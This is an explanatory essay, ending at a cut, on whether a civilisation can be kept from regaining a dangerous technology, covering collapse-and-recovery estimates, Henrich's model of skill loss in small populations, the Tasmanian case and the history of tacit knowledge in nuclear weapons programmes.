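# Can a civilisation be kept from regaining a dangerous technology?

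## What does it mean to hold a civilisation below a technological ceiling?

A technological ceiling is a level of capability that a society does not pass, whatever the reason. Societies sometimes lose technologies through war, collapse or deliberate disarmament, and sometimes regain them. People who write about global catastrophe, arms control and artificial intelligence often ask whether anyone could deliberately set such a ceiling and keep a society that was once above it from passing it again.

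A capability threshold is the point at which a society can do some specified thing, such as build a nuclear weapon or a superintelligent AI (a machine far better than people at practically all intellectual work). A reset is an event, accidental or deliberate, that puts a society back below a threshold it had reached. Examples are a worldwide collapse of industry and an air raid that leaves one country unable to build a nuclear weapon it could previously have built. A reset happens once, and people can try again afterwards. Repeated suppression means blocking or undoing every new attempt to reach the threshold, for as long as attempts continue. The enforcing authority is the state, coalition, world government or machine that does this. A breach is an attempt that gets past the authority and reaches the threshold.

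### Easy nukes

A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows why a reset might not be enough. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

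Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he would fail. He could not persuade his colleagues not to publish without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would guess at the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. In what Bostrom counts as the optimistic version, governments might respond to the destruction of a few cities by trying to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, using informants, police raids and on-the-spot execution of anyone who kept them.

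In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The collapse might end only when society has declined so far that nobody can assemble a bomb from stored materials or the scrap of ruined cities. Even this terrible reset would not remove the danger permanently. The survivors would remember how the bombs worked and pass it on, and the danger would return as soon as anyone relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators. If the knowledge were forgotten, people would rediscover it once they took up nuclear physics again.

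In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability of this kind opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It closes when protection becomes affordable, or when technological regress makes the weapon infeasible again, in which case it stays closed only as long as the regress lasts. His example is a hard case because the bomb requires glass, metal and electricity, which any recovering society would want for other reasons. The threshold for the bomb is therefore about the same as the threshold for ordinary industry. Real nuclear weapons are easier to police because they depend on a few scarce and conspicuous precursors (a precursor is any material, machine, skill or piece of knowledge needed on the way to a threshold). An authority could in principle monitor uranium without restricting materials such as glass.

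### Four futures and a conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) divides humanity's long-run prospects into four categories. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off, near where it is now or somewhat higher, and stays there. In posthumanity, technological or economic development reaches a level that would radically change the human condition, whether through altered biology or by some other route. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar classification, with a separate category for expansion into space. In this classification, survivors of a catastrophe may remain at a low level of development, recover, or recover and then suffer another catastrophe.

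Any technological ceiling falls under either the recurrent collapse or the plateau scenario, and Bostrom thinks both are unlikely to last. Part of his reason is his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to sand poured into a large box that represents all the capabilities technology could give. The way you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

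The conjecture is about obtaining a capability, which a society might do without ever using it. "Technology" here means the transmissible information people need to make an artefact such as a tractor, not the artefact itself. Destroying every tractor on Earth would destroy a great deal of capital but, in this sense, no technology.

The conjecture applies only if research does not effectively stop everywhere, as it would if industry collapsed for good or rulers shut the laboratories. Bostrom also grants that it could be false in two ways even if research continues. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed.

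Repeatedly suppressing a single technology is an attempt to make the conjecture false in that last way. We can't use the sandbox metaphor to judge whether the attempt would work, because it depicts research that nobody opposes. But it does illustrate that the suppression could never stop, because research in other fields, including unrelated ones, would keep contributing to the forbidden technology.

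### Why collapse would not repeat for ever by itself

Bostrom argues that repeated collapse could keep civilisations below a technological ceiling, without any authority enforcing it, only if the cause of collapse met three demanding conditions. It would have to affect every civilisation that rises, since a single exception would break the pattern. Even an advanced society would need to have no realistic chance of counteracting it. And it would have to be mild enough, every time, to leave survivors who can rebuild. Soil exhaustion, war or top-heavy administration might each bring down a particular society, but it is much less clear that any of them would bring down every society and always leave such survivors.

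So endless collapse and recovery needs, in his phrase, "a carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that keeps civilisation's level within a narrow band, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. Even then, each cycle carries some chance of ending in extinction or in civilisation breaking out above the band. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough from one cycle to the next, the pattern eventually ends with probability one.

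A recent simulation gives some idea of how delicate the calibration is. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) modelled ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. They chose the settings of one, "Ouroboros", so that resource use alone could cause repeated collapse. Its society starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it runs out after about 615 years. It then loses 40 per cent of its technology, lies dormant for 70 years, and starts again with 35 per cent of the original stock, which lasts roughly another 215 years. The society therefore collapses twice in the millennium, but it would collapse three times if it recovered 15 per cent of its resources or less, and once if it recovered 60 per cent. When the modellers also varied the rate of depletion, the number of collapses ranged from none to eight.

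These settings are assumptions, not measurements, so we cannot use the exercise to estimate how often real civilisations would fall. It does bear out the word "calibrated". The Ouroboros society uses up its stock at the same rate however advanced it is, and nothing else in the model responds to the level of technology either. On the published settings, technology reaches about 1.9 times its starting level before the first collapse and only about 1.5 times before the second. These peaks are a by-product of the shrinking stock rather than a true ceiling, and a society that used its stock more slowly would exceed them.

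Holding a civilisation below a technological ceiling requires some way to measure its capability. An enforcing authority could monitor capability directly and act when a society came near the threshold. In principle, it would also meet Bostrom's other requirements: it would apply to every attempt, it could strike while the society was still too weak to resist, and it could stop short of extermination. Bostrom does not himself give an authority this role. He comes closest when discussing the plateau, which he thinks has "a bit more staying power" than the cycle because a very stable political system, with far greater powers of surveillance and population control, might choose to preserve the status quo.

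Repeated suppression would combine the two. The society could rise and fall any number of times, so the ceiling itself would not need to be permanent, but the authority enforcing it would have to keep the same means and purpose permanently.

### What can hold a ceiling in place

A society might stay below a technological threshold because the technology is too hard, because it lacks some input, because its people choose restraint, or because someone enforces a limit. These four situations could look alike to an outside observer for centuries, but they would end for very different reasons.

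Difficulty is the weakest candidate for a permanent ceiling. If a civilisation can reach the technology through a long series of feasible steps, difficulty only delays it. Bostrom allows one exception, for enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Such a barrier would have to block every route to the capability. Difficulty alone is also a poor explanation for why a society would fail to regain a technology that similar people once developed, though they may have used materials that their descendants no longer have.

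Missing inputs are more plausible after a reset. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) uses the term "crunch" for futures in which humanity survives but never regains or surpasses high technology. One possible cause is depletion of the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although plentiful surviving information would make recovery easier. Such a ceiling needs no enforcement, but nobody can choose its level, so it might stop a society far below the threshold that anyone was worried about, or fail to stop it at all.

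Holding a civilisation below a technological ceiling requires restraint that spreads everywhere and lasts. Bostrom asks how enough unwillingness to develop the technology would arise despite the current momentum of research, how it would reach every country and underground movement, and how it would survive attempts to overturn it over tens of thousands of years. Worldwide mind control or total surveillance might achieve this, but either could change human life so much that the result would already count as posthuman.

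The same catch applies to enforcement, because the authority may need technology well above the ceiling it imposes on others. *Existential Risks* outlines a scenario in which a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, makes its government secure against revolt, and permanently limits development. (Bostrom's later proposals for policing and world governance are instead meant to let a world live with dangerous knowledge.) In David Weber's Safehold novels, among them *Midst Toil And Tribulation*, the characters expect an orbital bombardment platform to strike any electrical generating plant it detects, though it seems to ignore steam engines.

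In practice, the causes overlap. In the easy nukes story, the police enforce a limit by confiscating glass, which makes an input scarce.

### First arrival and return

Stopping people from inventing a technology is different from stopping them from regaining it. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation prevents innovation more easily than proliferation. It reasons that once a technology exists, other countries can copy it far more easily, because the designs and skills are available and the benefits are plain.

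That argument is about copying from a working industry, and a reset may leave no such industry to copy. But it would probably leave the knowledge that the technology is possible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". People who remembered Hiroshima would not make that mistake, and people who know a goal is reachable will put up with more failure on the way to it.

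The enforcing authority has also learned which capability to fear and what the last approach looked like, but the next approach may look different. Bostrom would discourage research into separating uranium isotopes by laser, because any method that yields weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint removes a barrier to proliferation. An authority that had learned to look for big plants with big power lines might miss a small one. It therefore makes sense to define a threshold by what a society can do, since a list of banned machines covers only the routes that people have already tried.

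### One technology or technology in general

A ceiling can also be narrow or broad. Bostrom quickly dismisses broad ceilings because halting technology in general would require inventive activity to nearly stop everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He is more open to limited curbs on especially dangerous lines of work. He would even welcome regress in uranium enrichment, though he doubts that targeted regress is possible.

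Setting a narrow cap requires at least knowing where to put it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Bostrom by proposing a map of possible technologies, a "tech tree", that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. An authority guarding against a technology's return already knows where that technology lies on the map, but not all the paths that lead to it.

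The conjecture also counts against a narrow cap, because it applies as long as development efforts continue. A broad cap, if it worked, would stop those efforts. Under a narrow cap they continue, and general progress in instruments and understanding could, as Bostrom describes, make a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. A narrower cap burdens everyone else less, but it also allows more research to carry on around it.

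One response is to treat the cap as a delay. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after. He admits that this doesn't solve the problem by itself if protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction. The cap then has no natural end date, and ordinary research will keep making it easier to breach undetected, unless that research improves detection faster.

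## Would a civilisation that was thrown back recover if nobody stopped it?

It probably would, but published estimates of how long recovery would take range from about a century to more than 30,000 years. The recovery time determines how often an enforcing authority would have to act. If industry came back within two centuries of every reset, the authority would be busy almost all the time. If it took 30,000 years, the authority would have to stay ready for more than twice as long as people have farmed.

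### Inventions made more than once

Farming began separately in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, and writing arose independently in at least Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. Neither can have depended on one lucky society. Farming likely began in so many places at around the same time because growing crops required the stable, mild climate that followed the last glacial period, about 11,700 years ago. Luisa Rodriguez, who drafted a study of recovery from collapse in 2019 and 2020, cites this as the leading hypothesis. On that view, people may go without farming for 200,000 years until the climate allows it, then develop it quickly.

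Modern inventions often have several independent inventors too. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Their search covered 1420 to 1901. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites the steamboat from their findings, with five men each credited as its sole inventor. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any one inventor.

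The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appear to have been made only once because rivals gave up when they heard that someone had got there first. His follow-up essay, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

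This is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but much weaker evidence about a society that has lost the preconditions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray reached the patent office within hours of each other in 1876, but both had batteries, wire and an existing telegraph industry. Their near-tie doesn't show how often a society acquires those things. A list of multiple inventions also leaves out anything that people could have invented but didn't.

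Industrialisation began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez points out that this doesn't prove it was a fluke, because the world was already so connected that other countries copied Britain before they could industrialise on their own. Some historians think the Roman Empire came close, and some think the same of China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. If a growing market was enough, both did come close, and a civilisation that was thrown back should industrialise again fairly soon. The wait could be very long if industrialisation also required cheap coal, high wages and a culture of experiment at the same time.

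### How long might industry take to return?

Rodriguez considers a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both farming and industry. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable. After that, she assumes industry has the same chance of returning each year. Her central guess is an average wait of 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent chance that the actual wait falls between 500 and 30,000 years. In a more pessimistic version, where only one in ten re-runs of history would have industrialised as early as ours did, the average wait is 90,000 years.

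She then adjusts for what survivors would have that early farmers didn't:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and artefacts | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

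The low figures multiply to about 3 and the high ones to 90. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives her final ranges of 100 to 3,700 years in the central case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the gloomy one.

Most of the minimum speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without it, the other factors together multiply the speed of recovery by roughly 0.5 to 9, so recovery could be slower than the first industrialisation. Her central range would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years. These ranges are for the average wait, and if the chance of recovery is the same every year, there is a one-in-twenty chance of waiting at least three times the average.

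Humanity would have to survive long enough to recover. If recovery and natural extinction each have a constant yearly chance, and take M and E years on average, recovery comes first with probability E/(E + M). This formula reproduces Rodriguez's figures. The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. Setting E at 870,000 and M at 30,000 gives a 97 per cent chance of recovery. Using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years gives an upper limit on the risk of about one in 14,000 a year, and the chance of recovery drops to 32 per cent. Both calculations understate the chance of recovery by taking upper limits on the natural risk, but they also leave out any danger that people create, which would lower it.

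Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it. She warned that parts were probably substantially wrong, and said she had become somewhat more worried about stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Jeffrey Ladish expected a quicker recovery. In *Update on civilizational collapse research* (2020), he thought that most collapses would be temporary, with complete recovery in decades to a couple of hundred years. He relied heavily on states' capacity to plan and coordinate, and gave post-war Germany and Japan as examples. A reader objected that Germany had lost roughly 10 per cent of its people and Japan 5 per cent, far less than in a collapse of civilisation. Rodriguez's and Ladish's estimates are partly about different disasters, since Rodriguez starts with hunter-gatherers and Ladish has in mind a world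 where states may still be able to rebuild.

One reader of Rodriguez's draft argued that even hunter-gatherers might recover in only about 200 years, because inventing the machines originally took most of the time and survivors would have wrecks and diagrams to copy. Some of her own evidence supports this. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but a survivor could scavenge one and use it to cut more. Having an example to copy isn't always enough, though. By her account, people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the concrete Pantheon was still standing. She expects books to let survivors relearn such skills next time. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

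### Doing it again without the easy fuel

Industrial society has already used up much of the fossil fuel that was easiest to reach. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's research, had earlier addressed this problem in an *Aeon* essay, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015). The Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." Survivors could generate electricity from wind and water, but they would also need a great deal of heat to smelt metal and make glass and cement.

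Wood could supply some of that heat. In a passage reposted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell says that a hectare of coppice (trees cut regularly so that they resprout from the stump) gives as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. But woodland competes with farmland, and a growing society needs more of both. Britain escaped this limit by mining more coal from the mid-sixteenth century onwards, and by 1850 it was mining about 50 million tonnes a year. On Dartnell's figures, replacing that coal with wood would have taken five to ten million hectares, or a fifth to two-fifths of the island. He thinks a society without coal would have to industrialise somewhere with large forests and fast rivers, such as parts of Scandinavia or Canada.

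Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal remains near the surface. A single surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. But that rate of output depends on heavy machinery that survivors wouldn't have at first. She also suggests charcoal, which burns hotter than coal, though it needs the same land that Dartnell worries about.

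Expensive fuel might stop industry from ever taking off, not just delay it. Another reader of her draft pointed out that economic growth might be slower than population growth if fuel were expensive. Extra output would then go into feeding extra people, as in most pre-industrial societies.

*Should we buy coal mines?*, a 2022 post, examines a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill to buy mines and leave the coal in the ground. A reader guessed in the comments that industry would fail to return after 5 per cent of collapses, and that doubling the remaining fossil fuel would cut that risk by only about a twentieth. Nobody has measured either quantity, but if these guesses are right, a lack of fuel is only a small part of the risk.

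Resource depletion could become a major obstacle to recovery if collapse happened repeatedly. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure about many times. If an authority let industry regrow before each reset, depletion would therefore make the forbidden technology somewhat harder to regain. The serious drawback is that scarce fuel would block ordinary industry too.

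### Getting started again at a lower level

Resources also drive the simulation by Blanco and colleagues that produced the Ouroboros future. They ran each of their ten futures 200 times and measured its duty cycle, the fraction of the 1,000 years in which a civilisation is technologically active. The average duty cycle ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 across the futures. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run.

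The simulation's rules make civilisations recover, so we can't use it to find out whether real ones would, but it can show how little a restart may achieve.

"Living with the Land" has the lowest duty cycle of the futures, at 0.38. Its civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, then restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. This cycle of dormancy and restart repeats, so the civilisation is active for about 384 years of the millennium.

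But in the model, a society counts as active whenever it has resources, however primitive its technology. In this future each collapse destroys 80 per cent of technology, and 24 years isn't long enough to rebuild it. With the published settings, technology peaks at 2.4 times its starting level before the first collapse, 0.63 times before the second and 0.27 times before the third, and later peaks settle near 0.18. The society keeps recovering but never comes close to its old capability. The short growing period and the heavy loss of technology each time keep it below that level without anyone enforcing a limit.

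### Why small populations can lose skills

A society may also lose technology without a catastrophic loss of resources. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a mathematical explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

Suppose N people practise a skill such as making nets, and every learner in the next generation tries to copy the best practitioner. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich represents the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Its peak is α below the teacher's skill, so α measures how far a typical learner falls short. Its spread, β, measures how much learners differ.

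If the present generation's skills follow a Gumbel distribution with its peak at *a*, their average is *a* + εβ, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The best of N practitioners has, on average, a skill of *a* + β(ε + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The next generation copies that person. Its peak is therefore at *a* + β(ε + ln N) − α, and its average is εβ above that. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the change in average skill per generation:

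**change = −α + β(ε + ln N)**

Copying losses pull skill down. Variation among learners pushes it up, and does so more strongly in a large population, which is likely to have a better best practitioner. The two effects cancel when ln N = α/β − ε, so the critical population is

**N\* = e^(α/β − ε)**

With fewer learners than N\*, average skill declines.

The critical population rises steeply with the difficulty of the skill. If α/β is 5, about 83 learners are enough. If it is 8, the skill needs about 1,700, and if it is 10, about 12,400. So if the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 800, a skill with a ratio of 5 keeps improving, but one with a ratio of 8 starts to decline. People may occasionally reinvent the better technique, but it disappears again because there are too few learners to preserve it. The decline stops when the remaining skill is simple enough for the smaller group to pass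 on.

Henrich checked two of his assumptions. A different bell curve made no qualitative difference, and letting some learners copy their parents slowed the change but left N\* the same. He kept the assumption that the other learners can identify the best practitioner and learn from them, which favours large populations.

### The Tasmanian case

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Henrich estimates that in a population of about 4,000 that divided work by sex, any one skill would have had some 800 to 1,000 potential learners.

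The best evidence that Tasmanians lost skills, rather than never developing them, comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as Henrich's model predicts for a simpler skill.

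The loss of fishing is more contentious. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago and absent after about 3,800 years ago. Everett Bassett argues that the fish may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich answers that seal bones still appear in the deposits after the fish bones stop. He adds that his case doesn't depend on fishing, since it would be almost as puzzling if coastal people in a cool climate had never fished.

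Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre might have protected them from the weather better than clothes did, and hunting seals and seabirds might have been a better use of their time than fishing. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees further south on similar food and used bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. That makes it hard to explain all the losses by climate, though some of them may still have been sensible choices.

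Chance is another possible explanation, since the few people in a small group who know a craft may die or have no pupils. But Henrich argues that crafts lost by chance would reappear from time to time, and that chance wouldn't affect the most complex ones in particular.

A comparison of 23 foraging peoples supports Henrich up to a point. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting technology. The Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They numbered about 5,500, more than the Tasmanians, which suggests that isolation mattered as much as population size. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Henrich hadn't measured α or β for any real tool. His equation explains how population size could cause a loss, but without those values we can't use it to calculate how many people a particular technology needs.

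### A ceiling with no enforcer

If Henrich is right, a small, isolated population can be limited to simpler technology for thousands of years even if nobody holds it back. That limit can rise when the population grows or has more contact with other groups. People in the Banks Islands of the Pacific lost the skill of making canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island had begun to regain it, though their boats were still crude.

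This would be much harder to sustain across the whole world. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people today, about eight million would remain, some 2,000 times the population of pre-colonial Tasmania. They would all have to stay in small groups that hardly ever met, since a single group that grew could pass the threshold alone. Rodriguez expects skills to decay while survivors are few and to build up again as their numbers grow. But she thinks survivors could get stuck if poor farming knowledge kept the population small and the small population produced few new ideas about farming. Books make that less likely, because a learner with a good manual doesn't depend entirely on the best living practitioner.

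The same mechanism may still affect specialised work in a large society, because N is the number of people learning a particular skill. A country of millions may have only a few hundred people who can do some demanding industrial job. If they stop training successors, the country could lose that skill while keeping the rest of its technology.

A ceiling of this kind depends on how hard a skill is to learn, not on how dangerous it is. It might stop people building jet engines or making modern medicines, but it would give little protection against Bostrom's imaginary bomb of metal and glass, which would be simple enough for a small group to remember.

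## Can the knowledge be lost or withheld?

Bostrom thinks nobody can undo a discovery. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys whatever civilisation invents it. If he is right, an enforcing authority can never get rid of a dangerous idea and can only control what people do with it.

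The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense" if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Much of what designers know is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and documents don't fully capture. This knowledge might not survive a gap of two generations, even though textbooks would. If it were lost, anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to redevelop it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why that should be easier than the first time.

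### What Los Alamos turned out to need

By early 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well. Some thought the only hard part would be producing the fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium). Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, had estimated that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries.

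Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the essay. Some were there because the laboratory had decided to purify plutonium on site. Many others worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

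Even in the late 1980s, very few people were skilled at designing nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One said that the United States had about fifty good designers at the time. A trained physicist needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

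These designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since its importance was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to put more faith in their programs.

### Copying a bomb

None of the later programmes with known dates built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme. This suggests that documents are not enough, because a country with a good description of the bomb should otherwise have been able to build one faster.

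| Programme | Start | First test | What it had to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nuclear physics and the general idea |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy at Los Alamos |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | Some wartime experience with fissile materials |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little help with design |

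The Soviet team tried to copy the American bomb using material supplied by the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. In 1944, Britain planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. The British had also meant to copy the American bomb, but practical difficulties forced them to change the design.

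These dates don't isolate the effect of missing skill, because every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, and also point out that each new nuclear state's first test seems to have worked. The history of hydrogen bombs is also evidence against their argument. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight. Tacit knowledge seems to matter less for a country that already has a working weapons laboratory and knows that the next step is possible.

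MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore qualify their conclusion. People who tried again after a long gap would know that the task was feasible. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives, and they might find that a crude weapon needed much less skill than those in existing arsenals. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. The delay could be long enough for intelligence agencies to find a new programme before it succeeded, especially if it had to make fissile material again.

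### Slower, but not stopped

Michael Dennis accepts most of this, but in *The Less Apparent Component*, written for a CIA journal in 2013, he calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. His most striking example is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to the Los Alamos documents. Its first two tests fizzled, and one left the device's tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design, so inexperience was only part of the problem.

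Dennis adds that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. In the 1930s, laboratories often couldn't build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without a Berkeley student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Companies now sell accelerators. The standard method of copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands", but a machine now does it. As long as ordinary industry keeps building skills into equipment, a weapon may become easier to make each decade, even for a society that has given it up. A reset that destroyed the machines could make the weapon harder to build, because people who had only operated the machines would lack the older skills.

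Buying equipment isn't always enough to build a nuclear bomb. Iraq bought specialised machinery from several Western countries, but in 1991, after about fifteen years of trying, it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid had destroyed one of its reactors, and it was also short of skilled people.

Iran's difficulty was much smaller. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, kept destroying themselves. Technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat unbalanced the rotors. The engineers worked this out for themselves, and the problem probably delayed them by some weeks.

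Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states almost always used their own scientists, many of whom had trained in foreign civilian laboratories. After 1991, governments had instead feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to countries that wanted the bomb, but there was no mass exodus. An authority that wanted to stop the skill from spreading would therefore have to watch students as well as retired weapons designers.

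Uninvention is also difficult because institutions can notice that they are losing skills and do something about it, as Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and the sociologist Christopher Henke point out. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, discusses their 2012 study of how the American weapons laboratories coped without nuclear tests after 1992. The laboratories spent heavily on simulation and new experimental facilities, reorganised how they produced knowledge about weapons, and persuaded sceptics that "stockpile stewardship" could replace testing. Sims and Henke call this sociotechnical repair. So a weapons laboratory can stop testing, its most important activity, without losing its skills. But repair on that scale needs money and official support, which an enforcing authority would try to deny.

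### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much a newcomer could do with published information alone. The "Nth country" was whichever country might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons, and a third later replaced one of them. They had to design a bomb that would give a small country real military power, without access to classified documents.

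The project ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work over roughly two and a half years. The laboratory judged the resulting design credible.

This suggests that the difficulty of design alone would not keep a society below the threshold for long if its libraries survived. Unlike the first staff of Los Alamos, the physicists had twenty years of published research to draw on and knew that such a bomb worked. But they never had to build anything. They described each experiment they wanted to run on paper, and experienced weapons scientists told them what the result would have been. They could also assume that their imaginary country had fissile material and competent machinists. The exercise left out most of the work in which, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, tacit knowledge matters.

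### Fogbank

The American government later had trouble with that kind of work when it tried to resume making a material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had stopped making it in 1989, and the government needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by at least a year and cost about $69 million.

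Los Alamos later explained part of what had gone wrong. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern purification methods removed it. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew would not have solved the problem.

The delay was short, about a year for one material, but the agency had ample money, existing warheads to examine and a working nuclear industry. A society recovering from a reset might face dozens of such problems with none of those advantages. But the agency was trying to reproduce an old material exactly. It had rejected a cheaper substitute because it couldn't show with computer models that the warhead would work the same way. A country starting again could use anything that worked. The Fogbank case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to preserve an old design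 than of how long it would take to build some kind of bomb.

### Taking apart more than the weapons

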